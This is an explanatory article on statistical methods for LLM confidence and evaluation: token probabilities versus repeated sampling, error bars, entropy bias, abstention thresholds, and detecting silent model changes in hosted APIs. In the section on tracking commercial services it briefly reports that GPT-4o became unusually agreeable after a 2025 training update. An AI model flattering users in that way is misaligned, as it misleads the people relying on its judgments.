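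Token probabilities also had the highest correlation in 24 of the 34 subject fields. Stated percentages were best in five fields, the standard method in four, and the grade with the highest stated percentage in one. According to the paper, the 24 fields contain 98 per cent of the articles, but its list of field sizes suggests about 96 per cent at most. The other ten fields were mainly small ones in the arts and humanities.

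The percentages failed because more than half of the queries returned the same list: 10 per cent for 1*, 20 for 2*, 40 for 3* and 30 for 4*. The articles given this list all score 2.9, so the method can't rank them against one another.

The token probabilities succeeded despite coming from a worse prompt. When Thelwall and Yang ignored the probabilities and kept only the grade the model gave, the short prompt did worse than the standard one. Discussing the article before grading it seems to improve the model's judgment, but the extra information in the probabilities more than made up for skipping that step. Thelwall and Yang accept that averaging a very large number of standard answers, such as 100 per article, might still be the most accurate method, though it would be expensive.

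### The error of a weighted score

Token probabilities were often the same when Thelwall and Yang repeated a query, but not always. They give this example of five identical queries about one article:

| Query | Text of the reply | Probability of 3* | Probability of 4* | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two asterisks, then "Score: 3" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.10 |
| 2 | "Score: 3*" | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
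| 3 | "Score: 3*" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.08 |
| 4 | "Score: 3*" | 0.82 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
| 5 | "Score: 3*" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.08 |

The probability of 4* rose from 10 per cent in the first query to 18 per cent in the second. But the first reply opened with different characters, so the text before the grade may explain part of that change. The other four replies match word for word, and the probability of 4* still alternates between 18 and 8 per cent.

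Only 3* and 4* have any probability here. If p is the probability of 4*, the score is 3(1 − p) + 4p, or 3 + p, so an error in p produces an equal error in the score. The five values of p average 0.124 with a standard deviation of 0.052, so the average score is 3.124 with a standard error of 0.052/√5, or 0.023.

The errors in the two probabilities are exact opposites, because any probability added to 4* is taken from 3*. Treating them as independent would give a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) × 0.052, or 0.26, for a single score, which is five times too large.

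With more than two grades, softmax gives the general rule. A small change in the logit of grade k changes the score by pₖ(k − S) times as much. If each logit has independent noise with standard deviation s, then

SD(S) = s × √[ Σₖ pₖ² (k − S)² ]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for 4*, 0.2 for 3* and 0.2 for 2*, so the score is 3.4 and the square root is 0.46. Noise of 0.33 in each logit, about what the five queries above imply, would then give the score a standard deviation of about 0.15. It is simpler, though, to calculate the score for each query and take the standard deviation of those scores, which accounts for any correlation between the errors without a formula.

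The five values have a standard deviation of 0.47 in log-odds, close to the estimate of 0.62 for GPT-4 in the causal-link study. However, Thelwall and Yang chose this article to show that the numbers can change, and the values for many other articles varied less.

### Why counting is noisier

All five replies in the example gave the grade 3*. Counting answers alone would give a score of exactly 3 and would not show that 4* was also possible.

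If the model gives 4* with probability p, and a user counts n independent answers, the standard error of the share of 4* answers is

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For p = 0.1 and five answers, this is √(0.09/5), or 0.13, which is larger than p itself. The next table compares this with the error from reading the probabilities, assuming the single-query standard deviation of 0.052 from the example:

| Number of queries | Standard error from counting | Standard error from reading |
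|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

The formula is also awkward when all the answers are 3*, because the observed share of 4* is then zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero. But at p = 0.124, five answers will all be 3* about half the time. Five answers without a 4* show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that p is below 0.45.

Counting is noisier because it adds the random draw of the token to the variation in the probability. Let pᵢ be the probability of 4* in query i, and p̄ the long-run average of these probabilities. The variance of one counted answer, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts:

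p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first part of the variance comes from the draw and the second from run-to-run variation in pᵢ. Reading the probability removes the first part. In the example, the total variance is 0.109 and the variance of pᵢ is 0.0027, so the draw accounts for about 97 per cent of the total.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same reasoning to tests of model accuracy. If the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, reading probabilities removes two thirds of the variance of the average score. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. The paper also warns against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because the answers would no longer show how uncertain the model was. The model would always get a question right if it had previously done so 60 per cent of the time, and always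 get it wrong if it had previously been right 40 per cent of the time.

The extra noise in counted answers also weakens correlations. If p ranged evenly from 0 to 1 across articles, counting five answers per article would lower the correlation with any outside measure by about 15 per cent. This loss could explain much of the advantage that Thelwall and Yang found for token probabilities.

The noise matters much less for averages over many articles. With p = 0.1 and five counted answers per article, the error from counting falls from 0.13 for one article to 0.013 for the average of a department with 100 such articles. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) averaged five scores per article from the newer ChatGPT-5 mini. For departmental averages, the correlation with the assessors' grades reached 0.905 in one field and exceeded the correlation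 for citation rates in 31 of 34 fields.

### When reading the probability misleads

A program has to read the grade's probability at the right token position. In one reply that Thelwall and Yang print, the grade is the fourth token, after "Score", a colon and a space. The probability of "3" is 99.7 per cent there but 0.06 per cent at the first position, because the model was about to write "Score". Their program therefore looks for the first token that is a valid grade. They also limited replies to five tokens, so that the first grade in the text would be the model's answer and not part of a discussion.

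The probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose a model gives "hepatic" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of a diagnosis, then gives "adenoma" and "abscess" 0.5 each. The probability of "hepatic adenoma" is 0.45, but a program that reads only the first token would report 0.9. The program would also need to add the probabilities of different wordings of the same diagnosis. Counting repeated answers makes this easier, because a person or program can group the finished answers by meaning.

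Reading probabilities also loses its advantage when the model's reasoning has determined the answer and pushed pᵢ close to 0 or 1. Nearly all the variance then comes from differences between queries, which reading can't remove, so a hundred readings of 0.99 or 0.01 give about as much information as a hundred counted answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* therefore recommends token probabilities for questions answered without reasoning and repeated sampling for the rest.

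Software written to extract short answers can fail badly on longer ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports this problem in its own software, which took the answer to a multiple-choice science question from the first character or the last line of the reply. Five models scored between 70 and 90 per cent on ordinary prompts, but their measured accuracy fell to between 10 and 20 per cent when the prompt asked for reasoning. Applying a better extraction rule to the same replies raised the scores to between 47 and 71 per cent, so the software caused most of the apparent drop.

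### Twenty answers to each of 94 medical questions

Counting repeated answers is often the only option for reasoning models. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, used this method on 94 multiple-choice questions from a Korean medical society. Each question came with images and five possible diagnoses. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o answered every question 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent each time.

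Han and colleagues calculated several confidence measures from these replies. The majority share is the proportion of the 20 answers that went to the most common option. The agreement score uses entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are scattered:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, agreement = 1 − H / ln 5

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. The agreement score is 1 if all the answers are the same and 0 if they are spread evenly over the five options. The Top Weighted Score multiplies each option's share by the average confidence the model stated for it, and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers choose A with an average confidence of 80 per cent, and 8 choose B at 90 per cent, the results are 48 for A and 36 for B, so the Top Weighted Score is 48.

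The table gives each measure's AUC, which here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The accuracy column shows how often the majority answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Majority share | Agreement score | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
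| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

Repeated answers gave useful information about three of the models, most of all about Gemini. They gave almost none about GPT-4o, whose answers were about as consistent as Gemini's but right only 47 per cent of the time. The calibration error for GPT-4o's majority share was 0.413, so if the share was too high in every group of questions, it averaged about 88 per cent.

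Han and colleagues recommend the Top Weighted Score, which had the highest AUC for three of the four models. For Claude, the confidence stated in the first reply had a higher AUC. Because there were only 94 questions, the 95 per cent intervals for most of the AUCs extend about 0.1 on each side, so the differences between the measures in the last three columns are too small to rank them. Han and colleagues devised the score after collecting the data and say it needs testing on new questions.

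They found the agreement score better calibrated than the majority share, and suggested that the way the minority answers are spread carries extra information. The AUCs offer little support for this, because the two measures separate right from wrong answers almost equally well. A simpler explanation is that the agreement score is often lower. If 18 of 20 answers choose A and 2 choose B, the majority share is 0.90 and the agreement score is 0.80. When a model is overconfident, any measure that lowers high values will look better calibrated. The Top Weighted Score also lowers them, because it multiplies the share by a number below one.

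### How precise 20 answers are

The counting formula gives the random error of a majority share. With 20 answers, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 0.11, for a true share of 0.6, and 0.07 for a true share of 0.9. A program that accepts an answer when the majority share is at least 0.8 could easily make a different decision on a second set of 20. If all 20 answers are identical, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true share is above 0.86.

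The majority share is also too high on average when the options are close, because it is always the share of whichever option appeared most often in the sample. If a model is evenly split between two diagnoses, the true share of each is 0.5, but the larger share averages 0.59 in sets of 20 answers and 0.69 in sets of five.

Entropy has a matching bias, which makes the answers look less scattered than they are. Let p̂ᵢ be the observed share of option i and pᵢ its true share. The errors p̂ᵢ − pᵢ average out to zero, but the entropy formula curves downwards, so errors in either direction lower the result on average. The curvature for option i is −1/pᵢ and the variance of its observed share is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Taking half the curvature times the variance, and adding up over the k options that the model might choose, gives

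average bias ≈ −½ Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)/n = −(k − 1)/(2n)

With five options and 20 answers, the estimated entropy is too low by about 4/40, or 0.10. Dividing by ln 5 gives the error in the agreement score, which is too high by about 0.06. With five answers, the same formula puts the score too high by 0.25, but the formula is only a rough guide for so small a sample. If only two options have a real chance of being chosen, the bias is a quarter as large.

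A threshold chosen using 20 answers per question is therefore too lenient for five. Adding (k − 1)/(2n) to the estimate removes much of the bias, but k is usually unknown. If the user counts only the options that appeared, a question whose answers are all identical gets no correction.

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer answers. For Gemini, the correlation between the majority share and being right rose from 0.35 with five answers to just over 0.5 with 15. They conclude that about ten answers are enough to stabilise the results, but this applies to averages over 94 questions. For any one question, the majority share from ten answers still has a standard error of up to 0.16. Collecting more answers is also slow with reasoning models. GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes per question to produce 20 answers.

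### What five matching answers can hide

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler rule with only five answers. They gave 130 prompts to each of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a temperature of 0.7, for 520 combinations of prompt and model. The prompts included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without any digits.

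Any disagreement among the five answers was a strong sign that the majority answer was wrong. It was wrong in 61 of the 99 cases where at least one answer differed (61.6 per cent), compared with 40 of the 421 cases where all five agreed (9.5 per cent).

The paper reports that the exact entropy threshold hardly matters, because every threshold from 0 to 0.5 leads to the same decisions. With five answers, entropy is 0 when all agree, and the next lowest possible value, from a four-to-one split, is just over 0.50, so no threshold in that range can change a decision. The published results for higher thresholds imply that about 37 of the 69 cases with a four-to-one split were wrong, compared with 24 of the 30 cases with more disagreement.

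The rule missed 40 wrong answers, two fifths of all the errors. Arana and colleagues attribute them to misconceptions that the model repeats every time. In some cases, though, the answers may have matched by chance. If a model gives its most common answer 80 per cent of the time, all five answers in a set will match about one time in three. Repeating the test would then put many of those questions in the unstable group. Generating twenty more answers to each of the 40 questions would help distinguish these explanations.

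The rule also worked much better for following instructions (AUC 0.963) than for mathematics (0.680) or multiple-choice questions (0.656). In the instruction task, the researchers used a program to check whether each text obeyed the instruction, and measured how often that verdict changed instead of comparing the texts with one another. The rule therefore used information about correctness that would not be available for an ordinary question, so the multiple-choice result is a better guide to its value there.

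### A model's own threshold for declining to answer

In these studies, researchers measure a model's confidence and then apply an external threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models behave as if they had a threshold of their own. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the token probability of its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

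GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the logits by 4.1, a value they had fitted on 1,000 other questions. The result is what they call calibrated confidence. They then fitted a curve for the chance of declining at calibrated confidence C:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ))

T is the confidence at which the model declines half the time, and τ, called the policy temperature, sets how gradual the change is. The reported values are about 77 per cent for T and 20 percentage points for τ.

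The figure of 77 per cent for T is uncertain. It comes from a fit that includes confidence, question difficulty and other features, with the features other than confidence set to their average values. The paper's supplement also prints the coefficients for a fit that uses confidence alone, which give a T of 2.746/4.871, or 56 per cent. Both fits describe the same 1,000 decisions and should give nearly the same T, so one of the printed coefficients may be wrong. The overall results suggest a value in between. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions. If its average calibrated confidence was close to its accuracy of 64 per cent, T would have to be near 70 per cent to produce that rate.

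The wide spread of decisions around the threshold does not depend on which value is right:

| Calibrated confidence | Chance of declining if T is 77% | Chance of declining if T is 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 77% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Confidence has to rise by about 57 points for the chance of declining to fall from 80 to 20 per cent. With the threshold T at 77 per cent, the model would decline a quarter of questions even at 100 per cent confidence. The paper's chart shades a band of 10 points on each side of the threshold, but the chance of declining falls only from 62 to 38 per cent across that band.

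Kumaran and colleagues asked each question once with the option to decline, and had the software always take the most likely token. The spread therefore shows that different questions with the same measured confidence led to different decisions. It doesn't measure how often GPT-4o would change its decision if asked the same question again. Noise in the token probabilities is probably a small part of the spread. If GPT-4o's log-odds varied by 0.62 from run to run, as the causal-link study suggests for GPT-4, dividing by 4.1 would reduce that to 0.15, which would move a calibrated confidence of 77 per cent by less than three points.

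Much of the rest may come from measuring confidence under a different prompt. When the model could decline to answer, its top choice among the four real answers matched its earlier one on only 82 per cent of the questions. Its stated confidence also helped to predict whether it would decline, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the token probabilities.

They found stronger evidence that confidence affects the decision when they changed the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They added a pattern derived from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Gemma declined 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence.

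In a final test, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. Higher percentages made it decline more often, but the number in the prompt did not work as a literal cut-off. According to the fitted model, when the prompt set the threshold at 80 per cent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a calibrated confidence of about 99 per cent. Even with a threshold of zero, this point was at about 54 per cent.

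## Tracking a commercial service: telling random fluctuation from a changed model

Repeating a query measures run-to-run variation only if every query reaches the same model. A company that hosts a model can retrain it, store it in a coarser number format or move it to other hardware without changing its name. In April 2025 GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, which OpenAI reversed within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

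A fault can also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had an independent 16 per cent chance of meeting the fault, five repeated queries would all miss it 42 per cent of the time.

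### A permutation test on one token

Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks, and the log probabilities they recorded kept fluctuating. Checking whether two sets of log probabilities are identical would therefore raise constant false alarms, so their test treats each one as a random draw and checks whether the underlying distribution has changed.

The user sends the same short prompt N times, asking for one token of output and the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens, and later does the same again. The list of k tokens can differ between queries. A token missing from a list can't be more probable than the last token on it, so the test gives the missing token the lowest log probability on that list. It then averages each token's log probability over the N queries and computes

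S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token i at the two times.

In this invented example, N is 3 and k is 2. Asterisks mark the filled-in values:

| Query | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.90 | −1.40 | −1.40* |
| Monday 2 | −0.92 | −1.38 | −1.38* |
| Monday 3 | −0.88 | −1.42 | −1.42* |
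| Friday 1 | −1.10 | −1.50 | −1.50* |
| Friday 2 | −1.12 | −1.48 | −1.48* |
| Friday 3 | −1.08 | −1.52* | −1.52 |

The averages fall from −0.90 to −1.10 for A and from −1.40 to −1.50 for both B and C. The absolute differences are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, so S is 0.133.

The test checks whether chance could produce a difference this large by calculating S for all 20 ways of splitting the six queries into a Monday group and a Friday group of three each. If nothing changed between the two days, the labels are arbitrary, and the real grouping is no more likely than any other to give a large S. The p-value is the share of groupings for which S is at least as large as the real value. The real grouping and the one with the two days swapped both give 0.133, and the other 18 give 0.053 or less, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

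With three queries at each time, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.10, however much the model has changed. With four, it can be as low as 0.029. Chauvin and colleagues used ten, which gives 184,756 ways to split the twenty results into two groups of ten. Software normally tries a random selection of these splits.

### How small a change the test can detect

To evaluate the test, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They gave some versions extra training, from a single step to 512 steps. In others, they deleted some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or added random noise to them. They mixed the test prompts with real users' requests so that the log probabilities would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

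Two other methods served as baselines. One measures accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The AUC here is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself.

| Method | AUC (95 per cent interval) | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
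|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | About 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | About 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The yearly costs appear to assume one new round of prompts per hour, with earlier rounds reused. Resending all 20 one-token queries every hour would cost about $2.80 a year at the same prices.

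The overall AUC combines easy and hard cases. The log probability test reached an AUC of 0.9 when only about 0.1 per cent of the weights had been deleted. The algebra questions reached the same AUC at about 6 per cent, and Model Equality Testing at 50 per cent. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of extra training that uses fewer computing resources and changes a model less. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary training step.

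The choice of prompt made little difference. The longest of the 16 prompts, which had 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about 0.01 compared with the prompt "x".

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers. (An endpoint is one model offered by one provider.) The tracking ran for more than four months in 2025 and covered each endpoint for about 2.7 months on average.

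An hourly test at the usual 5 per cent level would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they used a stricter rule. For each hour, they computed S for two adjacent sets of 24 hourly queries. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined tracking (years) |
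|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues had written to some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. In two cases, a suspected change appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably 35 separate events.

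The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case on Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts between text and tokens. Such a change would not affect the model's judgment, but a program that looks for the token "yes" might no longer find it.

The result for OpenAI is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. No changes were detected in 6.9 years of combined tracking, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The rule also misses fairly large changes, because S exceeds 1.0 only if the probability of a typical listed token rises or falls by a factor of about 2.7. A shift of 0.5 in log probability would go unreported, yet a drop of 0.5 in the log-odds of a yes/no answer lowers a probability of 0.96 to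 0.94, crossing a threshold of 0.95.

Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code meant to help users identify the configuration behind a reply. They collected 69,600 readings for six model names over two months and concluded that none referred to a stable enough configuration, including the names of dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. This is consistent with the hourly tracking, because a company can change its server software, and therefore the fingerprint, without changing the log probabilities much.

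### Queries in one minute and queries across days

If a service's probabilities vary from day to day, five queries sent in one minute will show only part of the variation. Let w be the standard deviation of queries sent close together and b the standard deviation of the underlying level from one day to the next. The standard error of an average over D days, with M queries on each day, is

SE = √( b²/D + w²/(D × M) )

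Suppose w is 0.02 and b is 0.03. A user who sends five queries in one minute will calculate a standard error of 0.02/√5, or 0.009. The formula gives 0.031, more than three times as large, because the five queries share the same day's disturbance. One query on each of five days would cost the same and have a standard error of 0.016.

The permutation test has the same weakness. It assumes that if the model hasn't changed, any query could equally well have come from either group. If someone compares ten queries from one minute on Monday with ten from one minute on Friday, ordinary day-to-day variation may look like a changed model. In the hourly tracking, each set of 24 queries covered a full day, so both sets included busy and quiet hours.

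Noise also limits how small a change the test can detect. The causal-link study implied that the log-odds of a single GPT-4 query have a standard deviation of about 0.62. By a standard calculation, ten independent queries at each time would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.8 in log-odds at the 5 per cent level, which is a fall in probability from 0.95 to about 0.89. If the standard deviation were 0.044, the level estimated for a variable token on a single processor, the test would have the same chance of detecting a fall from 0.95 to 0.947.

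A change in the model can make an old threshold wrong even if the new probabilities are stable. Suppose a developer chose 0.95 because nearly all answers above it were correct, and an update lowers the log-odds of every answer by 0.5. An answer that scored 0.95 now scores 0.92, so the developer would have to lower the threshold to 0.92 to accept the same answers. If the update also changes which answers are correct, the developer has to check a new sample and choose the threshold again.

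Some changes are public. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed how both models process images. It kept the same model names and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The name "chat-latest" always points to the newest ChatGPT model, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026.

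### Which services return log probabilities in late 2026

In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues tested the endpoints listed by OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23 per cent) returned log probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned them for the five most likely tokens, xAI for eight and the others for 20.

Since then, the largest companies have withdrawn the feature from many of their newest models:

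| Models | Log probabilities | Maximum number of tokens listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3 models | No | – |
| Grok models before 4.20 | Yes | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 and newer | No | – |
| Claude | No | – |

Whether OpenAI's models can return log probabilities depends on whether the user can switch reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless the reasoning setting is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, does not mention log probabilities.

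Some users have received log probabilities for fewer than 20 tokens per position. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for requests of two or more tokens per position, while GPT-5.1 returned five. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still received an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

Google deliberately removed token log probabilities from its newer Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them. According to xAI's *Chat Completions* reference page, Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore requests for log probabilities without an error message, so a program has to check whether the response includes them.

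A service can technically return log probabilities from a reasoning model. Chauvin and colleagues received them from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on Crusoe. But the first token from such a model usually belongs to its reasoning, so that token's log probability can help detect a changed model but doesn't measure the model's confidence in its final answer.

### Tracking a service that returns only text

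Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test for model changes that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of 0.1, a shift of 0.1 in the difference between the two logits raises one token's probability from 50 to 73 per cent. If one token's logit were 2 higher than the other's, its probability would be almost 100 per cent both before and after the shift, so the change would not be detectable from the text.

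The method finds suitable prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose first output token varies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The method then checks whether the mix of first tokens changes over time. It was about as accurate as the best methods that use log probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. It requires control of the temperature, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow.

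OpenAI now sells yes/no probabilities as a separate product, the Decisions API. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) introduced it for general use in October. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna and answers questions with a fixed set of possible answers. For a yes/no question, it returns an estimated probability that a condition is true. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at the software company Box, which uses the service to sort business documents and sends lower-confidence cases to reviewers.

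Willison (2026), in *Release*, shows a query that asks whether a picture of two pelicans contains any mammals. The service returned a probability of 0.0, which has no finite log-odds, and any rounding would hide small fluctuations. A fixed question with a mid-range probability would be more useful for tracking the service. A user could send it every hour and apply the same permutation test to the probabilities from successive days.

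## Scoring with a model as judge: the variation that repeating one prompt does not show

Sending one fixed question every hour can show that a service has changed, but it tests a single wording on a single model. Many published results average thousands of model judgments, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that another model rates as safe. These averages can vary with the choice of replies, wording and judge. Repeating one prompt does not show that variation, which is often larger than the variation from run to run.

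### Splitting the variance between questions and answers

Suppose a test draws 100 questions from a large pool. A model answers half of the pool correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 60 per cent. The law of total variance splits the variance of one answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) into two parts:

total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question

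The averages 0.9 and 0.3 both lie 0.3 from the mean of 0.6, so the first part is 0.3², or 0.09. The variance of repeated answers to one question is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones. The second part is their average, 0.15. The total is 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4.

Asking each question more often shrinks only the second part. These are the standard errors of the test score, in percentage points:

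| Answers per question | From the answers | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these three quantities prediction noise, data noise and total noise. Rerunning the same 100 questions shows only the prediction noise. That is enough if only those questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list. Most tests are meant to measure performance on questions they don't contain, so the data noise counts too.

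The variance of the questions' observed averages overstates the data variance because it includes leftover prediction noise. With five answers per question, it is 0.09 + 0.15/5, or 0.12, which is a third too high. Using more questions doesn't remove this bias, so Wang subtracts the leftover noise. Wang also warns against estimating prediction noise from the spread of a few whole-test scores. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate has about 500 times the variance of one calculated from the answers to each question.

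### Comparing two models on the same questions

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. When two models answer the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions therefore cancels out of the difference between their scores:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions. An analysis that uses the covariance is called a paired comparison.

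Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or about 4 percentage points. Wang gives these rounded figures for the difference between two typical models:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
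| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang's theory explains why pairing and averaging work so much better together. It assumes that both models have the same chance of solving each problem, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most problems are either very easy or very hard. Half of each model's variance then comes from the problems and half from the answers. Pairing removes the variance from the problems and averaging removes the variance from the answers, so in theory none would remain. Real models differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them, which leaves the 1 to 2 points.

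Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the total noise in a paired comparison is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of tasks. Readers can therefore estimate this noise from published numbers. With 500 tasks and scores around 70 per cent, the noise is about 2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

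Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. In a comparison of two training runs on software tasks, it was about a sixth, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers would cut the total error to roughly a quarter. Temperature can change which noise is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. Wang's data come only from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for safety ratings or matters of taste.

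### Adding the judge and the wording

The finding about prediction noise concerns differences between models. For a single average score, other sources can matter far more. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. With N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the main terms in the variance of an average are

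Var = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(wording × judge)/(VM) + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR)

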